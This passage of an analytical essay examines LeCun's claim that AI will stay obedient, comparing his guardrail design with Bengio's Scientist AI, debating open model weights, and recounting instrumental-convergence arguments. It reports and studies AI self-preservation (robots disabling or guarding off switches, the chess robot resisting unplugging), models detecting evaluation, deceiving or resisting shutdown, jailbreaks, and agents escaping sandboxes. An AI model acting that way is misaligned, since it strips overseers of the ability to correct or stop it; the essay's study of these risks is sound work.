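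LeCun hopes that other costs will make the system kind. Byrnes imagined one way of building them to show how this might go wrong. People watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anybody nearby is happy or in pain. A neural network learns to predict the scores, and engineers then freeze it and put it in the cost module. Byrnes pointed out that a room of people strapped to beds and kept happy on heroin might score very well. Films with certain odd visual textures might score even better than real happy people, which could lead the system to keep making such films.

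In both cases the learned cost works well on the examples people labelled and fails in situations unlike them. The critic can also fail, because it has to estimate the costs of plans the system has never tried. Byrnes expects the planner to make both problems worse, because it will favour any strange plan whose cost is underestimated.

Byrnes says the scoring network is his guess at what LeCun had in mind, so its faults do not show that every version of the design would fail. One reader replied that the cost module would receive the world model's summary of the situation instead of raw video, which might make it harder to fool. Byrnes agreed that this could ease one of the two problems, but he raised another. The world model keeps learning, so the meaning of its summaries may change, while the hard-wired cost that uses them has to stay the same. The guardrail could therefore stop working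 even if nobody altered it. Another reader suggested slowing the world model's learning so that people and the other modules could keep up. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply, proposed changes to the design that might solve the problems Byrnes had found.

Byrnes thinks the task may be possible, because human brains somehow produce kindness and a machine with a similar structure probably could too. He objects that nobody yet knows what to write in the cost module, and that LeCun treats this as a minor detail.

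### Aircraft, laws and trial and error

LeCun treats AI safety as an engineering problem like the safety of aircraft. Engineers made flying very safe by repeatedly testing aeroplanes, finding faults and improving the designs, without first proving that flying was safe. In his slides, LeCun proposed a similar approach to alignment, in which developers would try designs out in sandboxes, closed-off environments where mistakes do little damage, and correct whatever went wrong. He added that people already have long experience of designing objectives for human and superhuman entities (presumably companies and other large organisations) by making laws.

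The comparison with aircraft is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect guardrails before development can start. Engineers could find many of the failures described above in a test kitchen and fix them before the robot was used near a real toddler. Testing works less well when a system behaves differently in use than it did in tests. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence that some AI systems, unlike aircraft, can detect when people are evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Aircraft engineers also learned a great deal from crashes, which killed a limited number of people and left investigators free to study the wreckage. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not get the chance to correct the design and try again.

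Byrnes worries that if researchers learn to build capable planners first and put off the cost module, they could publish a recipe for powerful, uncaring machines before anybody has one for safe machines. He would halt the rest of the research programme until someone had worked out how to make such machines safe. LeCun would presumably reply that nobody can work that out without systems to experiment on.

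The comparison with law can support either side. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use it to explain why goals are so hard to specify, because people with enough to gain will obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Legislators close loopholes after people have used them, and judges can interpret unclear rules by their purpose. In LeCun's design, the engineer who adds a guardrail after a failed test has a role like a legislator's, but nobody has the role of a judge unless people review the system's plans before it acts.

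### The exchange with Bengio

In February 2026, LeCun and Bengio disagreed about whether AI systems should have goals. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bengio proposed systems that make predictions without any goal, modelled on an idealised scientist. LeCun replied in a post, quoted in the personal blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, that no system can do anything useful without an objective and that his recommendation was "the exact opposite of Yoshua's". He argued that designers should give AI systems goals and build them so that they can do nothing except fulfil those goals within safety guardrails.

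The two did agree that large language models are "intrinsically unsafe". LeCun said this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. This is an important concession, because it means a machine could acquire human drives without going through natural selection. LeCun's confidence that AI will be obedient therefore applies to the objective-driven systems he hopes to build, but not necessarily to the language models that people can download today.

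Bengio and his colleagues also blame imitation, but add a second cause. After a language model has learned to imitate text, developers usually train it further by rewarding answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to care about the effects of its answers, at least in the sense that those effects shape what it produces. They call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. On their account, the problem is that today's models may already have something like objectives that nobody chose. LeCun's description fits a model with this further training less well than one that has only learned to predict text.

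The slides also contain a mathematical argument by LeCun against language models. A model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer would be correct only about 37 per cent of the time. But the formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Newer models often correct their own errors, and they complete long tasks far more reliably than the formula suggests. LeCun's point about imitation does not depend on this formula.

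### Scientist AI

Bengio calls his alternative Scientist AI. In the 2025 version, one part generates theories to explain the available data and another uses them to answer questions, and both track their uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can understand agents without being one, much as a historian can explain why a general invaded a country without wanting to invade it. They suggest using such a system to help scientists, check the actions of riskier AI agents and research how to build smarter AI safely.

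LawZero has since developed the idea around a component called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true. Two features are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals.

The first, contextualization, changes the training data by recording most text as a fact about who said what. An old advertisement saying that cigarettes are harmless becomes a record that a tobacco company made this claim, and the Predictor has to work out whether the claim is true. Similarly, the Predictor would treat a character's plea to stay alive as something to explain rather than a behavior to learn.

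The second feature, consequence invariance, means that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the team's result. He can make sure his prediction is correct by saying that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A Predictor trained only on a fixed dataset gets no reward for such tricks. As a further precaution, the 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen in a world where it did not exist or could not affect events.

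A Predictor does not act, so LawZero puts separate code around it, called a scaffold, which can use tools, search for information and pass on answers. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause a harm on the designers' list, and how likely that harm is if the system gives no answer. It withholds the answer if the difference is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, but also a 30 per cent chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the prediction. The formal version compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, an answer that raised it to 30 per cent would multiply the odds by about 42.

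Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They reason that serious harm would require many false answers that fit together. If it took 20, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of arising by accident, the chance of getting all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. But the errors may not be independent, because a single hidden goal or blind spot could produce all 20 at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in the training rewards a hidden goal, so one could arise only by chance. They argue that this is plausible but do not prove it, and their theorem does not cover honest mistakes. Since the guardrail relies on the same Predictor, a blind spot about some danger could affect both the answer and the check on it.

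In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says that its safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or more capable agents built on top of the Predictor. Critics say that leading companies are advancing so quickly that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

The two designs have more in common than LeCun's reply suggests.

| | Objective-driven AI | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
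| What makes predictions | A world model | The Predictor |
| What chooses actions | A planner looks for the lowest total cost | Separate code proposes actions, and a guardrail can block them |
| What the guardrail does | Puts a cost or limit on predicted states | Limits how far an action may raise the odds of harm |
| Where goals belong | In the cost module | Outside the Predictor, in code that people can inspect |

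Both men want to separate prediction from action, keep goals visible to people and check the predicted consequences before the system acts. Both distrust systems that copy people. LeCun is right that a useful system needs some objective, but the Predictor has one during training, which is to predict accurately. His own world model also learns to predict without being trained to bring about a particular outcome. They disagree mainly about whether to connect the predictor to a powerful planner.

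Bengio's design avoids that step at first but can face the same problem later. If the separate code proposes thousands of actions before the guardrail approves one, it will tend to find actions whose danger the Predictor has underestimated, just as LeCun's planner would. The guardrail also covers only the harms the designers listed. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and other controls on what the whole system can do.

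### Guardrails put in by training

Neither design is ready to sell. Companies mostly rely on the method LeCun rejects, which is to train a language model until it behaves well.

Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which language models flattered users, deceived people or resisted being shut down. They also note that malicious users sometimes get dangerous information out of a model despite its safety training. These cases show that trained guardrails can fail, but not how often.

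In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave a less encouraging summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, because Lindsey was describing what usually happens.

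Such failures give LeCun good reason to distrust guardrails that exist only as trained behavior. They also count against his own broader guardrails, because a system that has to learn from examples what human pain looks like could fail in the same way. Narrow, hand-written limits avoid this problem but have the gaps described earlier. Neither kind of guardrail can protect anybody if a person with a copy of the system removes the guardrails.

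### What has been built

The world model is the most developed part of LeCun's design. In slides from March 2024, he reported good results at recognising actions in video, but his group was still training its multi-level planner on "toy" problems. In 2025 LeCun and colleagues at Meta published V-JEPA 2, which learns from video and can plan simple movements for a robot arm. These projects test whether a machine can learn to predict and plan, but they provide little evidence about whether guardrails would hold in a system clever enough to find ways around them.

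LeCun now pursues the approach outside Meta. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*, a report on his session at the Delhi summit, lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. No published work appears to have tested his guardrail costs in a highly capable system. Scientist AI is also unfinished. Bengio and his colleagues have specified what contextualization must achieve but not a complete method for achieving it, and LawZero has proposed experiments to check the assumptions behind its theorem.

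*LeWAM* (October 2026) describes a model that jointly learns to predict the world and choose actions, building on the kind of world model LeCun favours. Its ethics statement says anyone who uses the system in the physical world will need "independent safety mechanisms".

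## How the claim is used to defend releasing model weights

Nobody has yet built the obedient AI that LeCun describes, but he has relied on the idea for years while arguing that companies should publish the weights of the models they already have. He seldom gives all the steps between the two in one place. Anyone who puts his posts, interviews and speeches together gets roughly this:

1. Intelligence brings no desire for power, and designers can add guardrails, so people will not lose control of AI because of anything in the AI itself.
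2. The dangers that remain are misuse and bad engineering.
3. An AI model is therefore a tool, or a platform on which other people build tools.
4. Governments should regulate what people do with the tool, and leave research and the release of models alone.
5. The greatest danger left is that a few companies will control AI, and open release is the way to prevent it.

LeCun came closest to making the whole argument in October 2023, in a long post on X replying to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He describes the post as a defence of open research in an archive of his posts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A forum page, *Regulate Us!*, reproduces the text. LeCun wrote that powerful AI systems driven by objectives would be safe because people set those objectives, including guardrails. He objected to rules for research, as opposed to products,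 because they treat researchers as "incompetent, reckless, self-destructive, or evil". He accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to capture the regulators. He warned that if regulation killed off open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control everybody's "digital diet".

He made parts of the same case in interviews. According to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he told Wired that AI would not have human drives, and that companies using it in fields such as pharmaceuticals would still have to follow the strict rules that already apply there. When TIME asked whether open release would remain right as systems approached human intelligence, he said that the "first-order answer is yes".

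In the 2023 post, however, LeCun conceded that his promise of safety did not cover the language models of the time, which were not driven by objectives. Companies were releasing those models, including Meta's Llama, so the releases needed some other defence.

### What LeCun told governments

LeCun's written statement to a Senate committee in September 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, defends openness without mentioning drives. He treated AI as a tool, comparing it to the microprocessor and the internet and saying that people would use it "for good and bad ends". He argued that openness makes AI safer, because outsiders can find faults, and that it would help keep the United States ahead. He also said that not every model can or should be open.

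In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024), the chairman, Mark Warner, thought LeCun sounded like the social media executives who had promised to democratise access and work out the guardrails later. LeCun answered that the models released so far were "basic infrastructure", of little use until adapted to a particular job. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, liked open infrastructure but was less convinced that open release was the best way to limit harm from specific powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's approach with ChatGPT, where developers send requests to the company's servers and the company can set rules.

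LeCun also described how Meta decides what to release. It gave the first Llama only to vetted researchers, but the weights leaked online within about a week. For Llama 2, Meta filtered the training data, and a separate group spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave. A company takes such precautions because it thinks a release could be a mistake. If so, governments also have some reason to take an interest in releases, unless they are content to let each company judge for itself.

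LeCun went further when he addressed the UN Security Council in December 2024. He said that foundation models, the large general models that other people adapt, "must be free and open source", and he wanted governments to unify their rules so that nothing hindered them. He reported 650 million downloads of Llama and 85,000 published models derived from it (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2024). He also repeated his promise that superintelligent systems would "do our bidding", with guardrails shaping their behaviour as "inviolable laws" would shape ours. But unbreakable guardrails are hard to reconcile with the kind of release he recommended, whose main attraction is that anyone can alter the model, as somebody had done to make each of those 85,000 derivatives.

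LeCun's keynote at UN Open Source Week on 23 June 2026 was mostly about culture and independence. The United Nations published an automatic transcript, and *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) has a tidier one. LeCun argued that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants and that every assistant is biased in some way, so societies need many different assistants, just as they need many newspapers. Since most countries cannot afford to build a leading model alone, he proposed that they train one together through Project Tapestry. Each participant would keep its data on its own computers and share only the model weights learned from that data. Everyone could then adapt the finished model to their own language and values.

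The US government helped LeCun's case earlier that month by blocking foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. LeCun attacked the decision at a Paris trade fair (Kitson 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). Sergio Gago of the software company Cloudera, who spoke after LeCun at the UN, said that institutions that thought they were buying a capability had found they were only renting permission to use it.

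LeCun did not say in the keynote that intelligence brings no desire for power, and his case for having many assistants does not depend on that claim. Loss of control came up only in the conversation that followed, when he called it "the sci-fi issue" and gave separate answers for language models and objective-driven systems. He again called language models "intrinsically unsafe", this time because somebody can always find a prompt that gets round their training, but said that they are not very smart and so not very dangerous. He said that objective-driven systems may one day be as smart as people, but that nobody will be able to get round their guardrails, "assuming their world model is accurate".

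The defence that language models are not smart enough to be dangerous fills the gap in the 2023 post. But unlike the no-drive claim, which was supposed to hold however intelligent machines became, this defence gets weaker as models improve. It is not a reason to publish the next model without checking it first.

### The printing press and "medieval obscurantism"

In the keynote, LeCun compared limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the use of the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". On 22 November 2026, he used the phrase against Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a post quoted in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). LeCun accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2, an early language model, so that governments would outlaw open models and Amodei would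 stay in control. He likened this to the Ottoman Empire banning printing in Arabic to protect its dogma. Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open models.

LeCun was replying to a video of Amodei testifying to the Senate in July 2023. Amodei argued that a company can no longer monitor or restrict a model once it has released it, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. That point holds whether or not the model has any drives, and LeCun's accusation about motives does not address it.

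GPT-2 is a stronger example for him. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research director, at first published only a reduced version because it feared the model would be used to produce fake news on a large scale, which did not happen. 观察者网 also cites a test in which Cornell researchers scored the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model got 6.91 and the next size down got 6.72, so holding back the largest version probably protected nobody. Both versions were fairly believable, however, so the scores do not show that the text was harmless. A false alarm about one weak model is also poor evidence about the risks of much stronger ones.

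The comparison with printing has some force, because it shows that a technology can have terrible uses and still be worth spreading. Presses produced many editions of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for hunting witches, yet hardly anybody now wishes that rulers had kept printing to themselves. The Ottoman example is weaker, because the historian Kathryn Schwartz has argued that there is little evidence for an Ottoman ban on printing. But a press only copies what somebody has written, whereas an AI agent can also carry out written instructions. The comparison therefore relies on the disputed assumption that a model is a passive tool.

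### Other defenders of the tool view

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, went further than LeCun in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, and thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with misuse.

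LeCun could hardly accept this argument as it stands, because he wants to build machines that pursue goals. A chess program is not alive, but it will still take its opponent's queen. The worry is about systems that act to bring about results, whether or not they are alive.

In a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended openness without claiming that AI wants nothing. He divided harms into intentional and unintentional ones. The unintentional harms ranged from bad health advice to systems that copy themselves or pursue a goal in ways that harm humanity. He argued that openness makes all of the unintentional harms less likely because more people can inspect the system. For intentional harm, he expected large institutions with more computing power to keep small bad actors in check.

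Inspection helps people find faults, but if a system copies itself, somebody has to find the fault in time, and the repair has to reach copies that the developer cannot update. Zuckerberg became more cautious, writing in 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the most careful version of the tool view. They argue that capability is different from power, and that people decide how much power a system gets. Their case does not rest on what machines want. A company is unlikely to put an AI in charge of anything important before it has proved reliable at smaller jobs. Engineers can also limit a system they do not trust, for example by giving it only the permissions it needs, monitoring it and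 cutting it off automatically when it misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to restrict models to a few organizations, because restriction fails badly once others obtain a model.

This argument could hold even if some models turn out to seek power, because many of the controls would work on a system with bad motives. But it depends on people using the controls, and somebody who downloads a model can give it all of their own permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a bank still decides what anyone else's software may do to its accounts.

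### Concentration of power without the no-drive claim

Jeremy Howard and Clement Delangue defend open models with arguments that don't depend on whether machines want power. Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, accepts in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee open models will do no harm. He points out that nobody could build a computer that can't be used to write a blackmail threat. He objects that restrictions would give the public only limited access to each model, while a few companies kept the full version, which is far more powerful. Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told a House committee in 2023 that open-source AI was "extremely aligned" with American values and interests, as VentureBeat reported. He argued that it spreads the economic gains among many small companies.

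If the no-drive claim is true, concentration of power is more alarming. A ruler or company that wants to dominate other people usually needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and staff, who sometimes refuse. A perfectly obedient AI would not refuse. If a few companies owned all such systems, the public's main protection would be those companies' good intentions.

A country that holds a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it even if a foreign company or government later withdraws access. This is possible only because nobody can recall the model, which is what worries Amodei. Open weights are a partial remedy, because the largest models need expensive hardware and the companies that publish them can stop releasing new ones.

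LeCun's suspicion of regulation is harder to accept in full. Large companies do sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, but Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* sensibly points out that not every safety rule has this effect. For instance, a rule that covered only the most expensive models would not apply to most start-ups.

### Bad engineering and the regulation of uses

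Even if no AI desires power for its own sake, people could still lose control of one that seeks power as a means to something else, as Russell's coffee robot does. LeCun attributes such failures to bad engineering. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes when AI agents went rogue in 2026. But if a badly engineered system can escape human control, attributing the failure to engineering does not remove the danger of losing control.

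Open release also changes who does the safety engineering, because everyone who downloads the model has to build their own sandbox, however good the developer's is. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 groups run a powerful model, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single company with the same safety record. LeCun would probably reply that the other 999 groups could contain the accident.

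Calling a model a tool does not settle how to regulate it either. Hammers and explosives both lack desires, but most countries restrict the sale of explosives and let anybody buy a hammer. Governments control access to a tool when it can do great damage before anyone can stop the person using it.

Regulating uses works well for a hospital that buys a diagnostic system, because the regulator knows where to find the hospital, but it works badly for a fraudster, who does not apply for approval. Ding told the senators that rules for each sector were a good starting point, but that the risks of a language model were harder to assess because it has so many uses. LeCun's distinction between research and products leaves unclear how to treat the central case, the release of weights, because published weights give researchers something to study and everybody else a working product.

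### If the claim is false

Suppose that some capable models do turn out to seek power. Several of LeCun's conclusions would still stand.

| Conclusion | If some capable models seek power |
|---|---|
| A few companies should not control AI | Stands, because those companies might also fail to control their models |
| Countries need assistants suited to their own languages and values | Stands, though models too weak to be dangerous may be enough for many purposes |
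| Outside researchers should be able to study models | Stands, and becomes more urgent, though supervised access might do |
| Governments should regulate uses and leave release alone | Fails, because a model could do harm that none of its users intended |
| Companies should publish their most capable models | Needs a new argument, because each new copy would be another system that somebody has to control |

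LeCun's case for openness is therefore stronger than his case against restrictions. Cultural diversity is a real benefit even if some models are dangerous, but it has to be weighed against the danger. The claim that intelligence brings no drive to dominate matters so much to the argument because, if it were enough to rule out loss of control, there would be no danger to weigh against that benefit.

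### If the claim is true

Even if no AI ever wants power, including as a means to other goals, people can still use AI for harmful purposes. In one respect misuse gets easier, because without its guardrails, LeCun's ideal system would help a con artist as readily as a doctor, having no purposes of its own that could conflict with the user's.

LeCun therefore needs separate arguments about misuse. He told TIME in 2024 that a RAND Corporation study had found that current models did not help people seeking recipes for bioweapons, but he said future systems were "a different story". At the UN in 2026, he said that language models almost never give information that is not in a textbook or library, and that building a bioweapon is far harder than having a recipe for one. He also argued that defenders against hacking can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and he was certain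 that the good guys are ahead.

LeCun's point about building weapons is good, since growing and spreading a pathogen takes equipment and practical skill. His point about libraries is harder to reconcile with the rest of his case. He told the Security Council that current AI was not a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks, and a little later that AI's effect on society might resemble that of printing. If AI spreads knowledge that widely, some of it will reach people who mean harm. LeCun can answer that far more people will surely use it well, but one successful attack with a pandemic virus could outweigh a great many good uses. He also accepts that language models can invent new things in mathematics and in code, and hackers work with code.

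Defenders benefit from AI that finds weaknesses, but they need time to fix them. A hospital may take months to install a fix for a flaw that an attacker can exploit the same day. Anthropic dealt with this in April 2026 by giving its Claude Mythos Preview model to only a few organisations, which could look for vulnerabilities before attackers had it, as Alcolea (2026) describes in *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*. Open release gives the model to attackers and defenders at the same time. A developer who shared LeCun's aim of keeping the good guys ahead could give defenders a few months' start and then publish the weights. LeCun would probably object that this lets a company or its government decide who counts as a defender, and his objection gets some support from the fact that foreigners lost access to Anthropic's models that June.

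## The safety reply: ordinary goals can give reasons to seek power

Safety researchers who worry about loss of control mostly accept that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. They worry that a machine might seek power as a means to ordinary goals, which it could do without emotions or a survival instinct. It would only have to choose its actions by their expected results and be able to work out that it will achieve less if somebody switches it off.

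### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He used "drive" to mean a tendency that an advanced AI system of any design will have "unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro considered the common answer that people can always unplug a dangerous machine. The chess robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If it expects its owner to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the owner, because its goal includes no objection to murder. It could also use money for chess books and tutors, and its goal gives it no reason to earn the money rather than rob a bank. It would resist an owner who tried to make it play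 checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

People told Omohundro that he was treating machines like humans, or that his argument applied only to systems that had evolved. He answered in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that the argument applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria. The chess robot is a better example, because bacteria evolved and companies consist of people, who also evolved.

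Omohundro did not think the danger was inevitable. He allowed for odd exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off. He also wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving machines goals that fit human values was extremely hard, though simple proposals tended to bring back the same incentives in a more complicated form. LeCun could agree with much of this. He differs from Omohundro mainly in expecting designers to counteract the drives routinely.

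Omohundro's claim that almost all advanced systems will have these drives assumes that such systems will behave like the perfectly rational agents of economics textbooks. He defended this assumption in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles for ever, using up fuel without ending up better off. Omohundro argued that an AI able to redesign itself would remove such inconsistencies until it behaved rationally. Bostrom is more cautious about a similar argument concerning inconsistent beliefs. He points out that an agent loses little by keeping them if it never meets anyone who exploits them. A system with inconsistent goals might therefore keep them too, and it would be harder to predict than the chess robot.

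### Bostrom's five convergent goals

Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five convergent instrumental goals and gives reasons why a particular agent might not pursue them.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | A possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | An agent that is still around tomorrow can keep working on its goal | A program with many copies can afford to lose one |
| Keeping its final goals | A future version with other goals would abandon the present one | An agent may take on the goal of keeping its promises, so that others will deal with it |
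| Improving its own thinking | Better decisions make success more likely | An agent with reliable expert advice may not need to be clever itself |
| Improving technology | Better tools produce more from the same materials | A new tool may cost more to develop than it saves |
| Gaining resources | Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal | Rivals may already hold everything within reach |

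Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of an animal that gives up intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock. It then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

The exceptions are compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which is about what is likely. Zador and LeCun's comparison with horns leaves out that a more intelligent agent, even if it values power no more for its own sake, is more likely to notice when power would be useful.

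Bostrom also warned against trusting such an agent just because it has behaved well so far. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because doing so lets it calculate more digits. It would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to calculate more by destroying humanity.

### The arithmetic of fetching coffee

Russell's version of the argument is shorter. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he criticised people who say we can just switch superintelligent machines off, as if the machines would be too stupid to anticipate this. His best-known line on the subject is "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which he repeated in lecture slides from 2019.

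Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 point to the robot, and there is a 0.1 chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves its off switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables the switch first, it is sure to deliver the coffee and score 1.

A designer can reverse the choice by charging the robot a penalty for disabling the switch. In this case, any penalty above 0.1 is enough. More generally, if the task is worth V, the chance that somebody switches the robot off is p, and the penalty is c, the robot does better by disabling the switch when

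V − c > (1 − p)V, or more simply, c < pV

So the penalty has to grow with the value of the task. If the task is worth 1,000, the penalty must exceed 100.

| The robot's choice | Task worth 1 | Task worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 | 900 |
| Disable it, with no penalty | 1 | 1,000 |
| Disable it, with a penalty of 0.2 | 0.8 | 999.8 |
| Disable it, with a penalty of 150 | −149 | 850 |

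A penalty of 0.2 protects the switch on an ordinary coffee run, but not when the task is worth 1,000. The guardrail for the robot carrying hot tea past a toddler had the same problem. A designer could instead forbid the robot to touch the switch, but the robot might still keep people from reaching it, for example by locking the kitchen door.

Some of the arithmetic supports LeCun's view. If the chance of interference were one in a million, the robot would gain only a millionth of a point by disabling the switch, and even a small effort or risk would outweigh that. Russell's example proves that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without an instinct to do so, but it doesn't show how strong that reason will be in a real machine.

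### The debate on Facebook

LeCun opened the debate in September 2019 by posting a link to the article he had written with Zador. According to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a commenter called Elliot Olds raised the main objection before Russell did. Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because that would interfere with making money.

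Russell then put the coffee example in mathematical form. He described a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In his version, the agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. However small that chance is, the best plan includes pressing the button. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

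When Bengio asked for his response, LeCun gave several. He said that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would leave out safeguards, and that the robot would lose interest in preserving itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also argued that any competent designer would include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved. If all that failed, he said, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine just to neutralise it. He expected the second machine to win every time if it had similar computing resources, because he thought specialised machines beat general ones.

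The answer about delivered coffee works for short errands but not for jobs with no natural end, such as managing a pension fund. Even after finishing a job, an agent can have a reason to keep acting. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, since each check makes it slightly more certain of success. It would do this only if checking didn't set back anything it cared about, so a small penalty for continuing to run would probably be enough to stop it.

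A more serious problem with LeCun's plan to add new terms later is that it works only if people can still change the machine's objective. A machine pursuing its present objective has a reason to prevent that, just as the chess robot had a reason to avoid learning checkers. Later in the debate, LeCun said that people could physically modify a machine's firmware, the software built into its hardware. That is true as long as they have access to it, but he did not explain what would keep a very capable machine from stopping them.

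Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was the best solution. He argued that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, and that an all-powerful one could protect its switch with a force field without harming anyone. Russell answered that pressing the button is the best solution in the model as he had defined it. He added that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

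Russell was right about his model, but Zador had a good point about real robots. Suppose the coffee robot faces a 20 per cent chance that people will catch it tampering with its switch and shut it down. Tampering now gives it an expected 0.8 points, less than the 0.9 it gets by leaving the switch alone. But if the robot becomes skilled enough to cut the risk to 5 per cent, tampering gives it an expected 0.95 points and is again the better choice. The threat of retaliation therefore protects people best against less capable machines.

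LeCun compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but no reason to expect carmakers to leave out the brakes. He also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hard-wired ones, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would seek dominance. But an instrumental goal can be strong if the task it serves is valuable enough. In the coffee example, protecting the switch is worth a tenth as much as the task itself, which is very little for an ordinary cup of coffee but 100 points for a task worth 1,000.

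Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell said that people already build such machines "all the time", because the standard method in AI assumes a fixed objective that the designers know to be correct. His example was social media systems that choose posts to maximise clicks.

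Bengio then summarised both sides and asked whether people can close the gap between intended and actual goals. LeCun replied with his comparison to law and added that machines would be easier to correct than people. To show that objectives can change quickly, he said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since dropped time spent in the app as a criterion.

Russell replied that Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one, so a system with power over billions of people had been running on a bad objective. He also cited fossil-fuel companies, which he said maximised a fixed objective, profit, without anyone having intended a threat to humanity. LeCun saw nothing unusual in the Facebook case, because people take corrective measures when bad side effects appear.

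Both of them can cite the Facebook example as support. It shows that competent designers do choose bad objectives and that they can fix them. But Facebook's system had no way of resisting its engineers, so we can't learn from it whether the fix would work on a machine that could resist. Bengio raised a related worry, arguing that as agents become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react.

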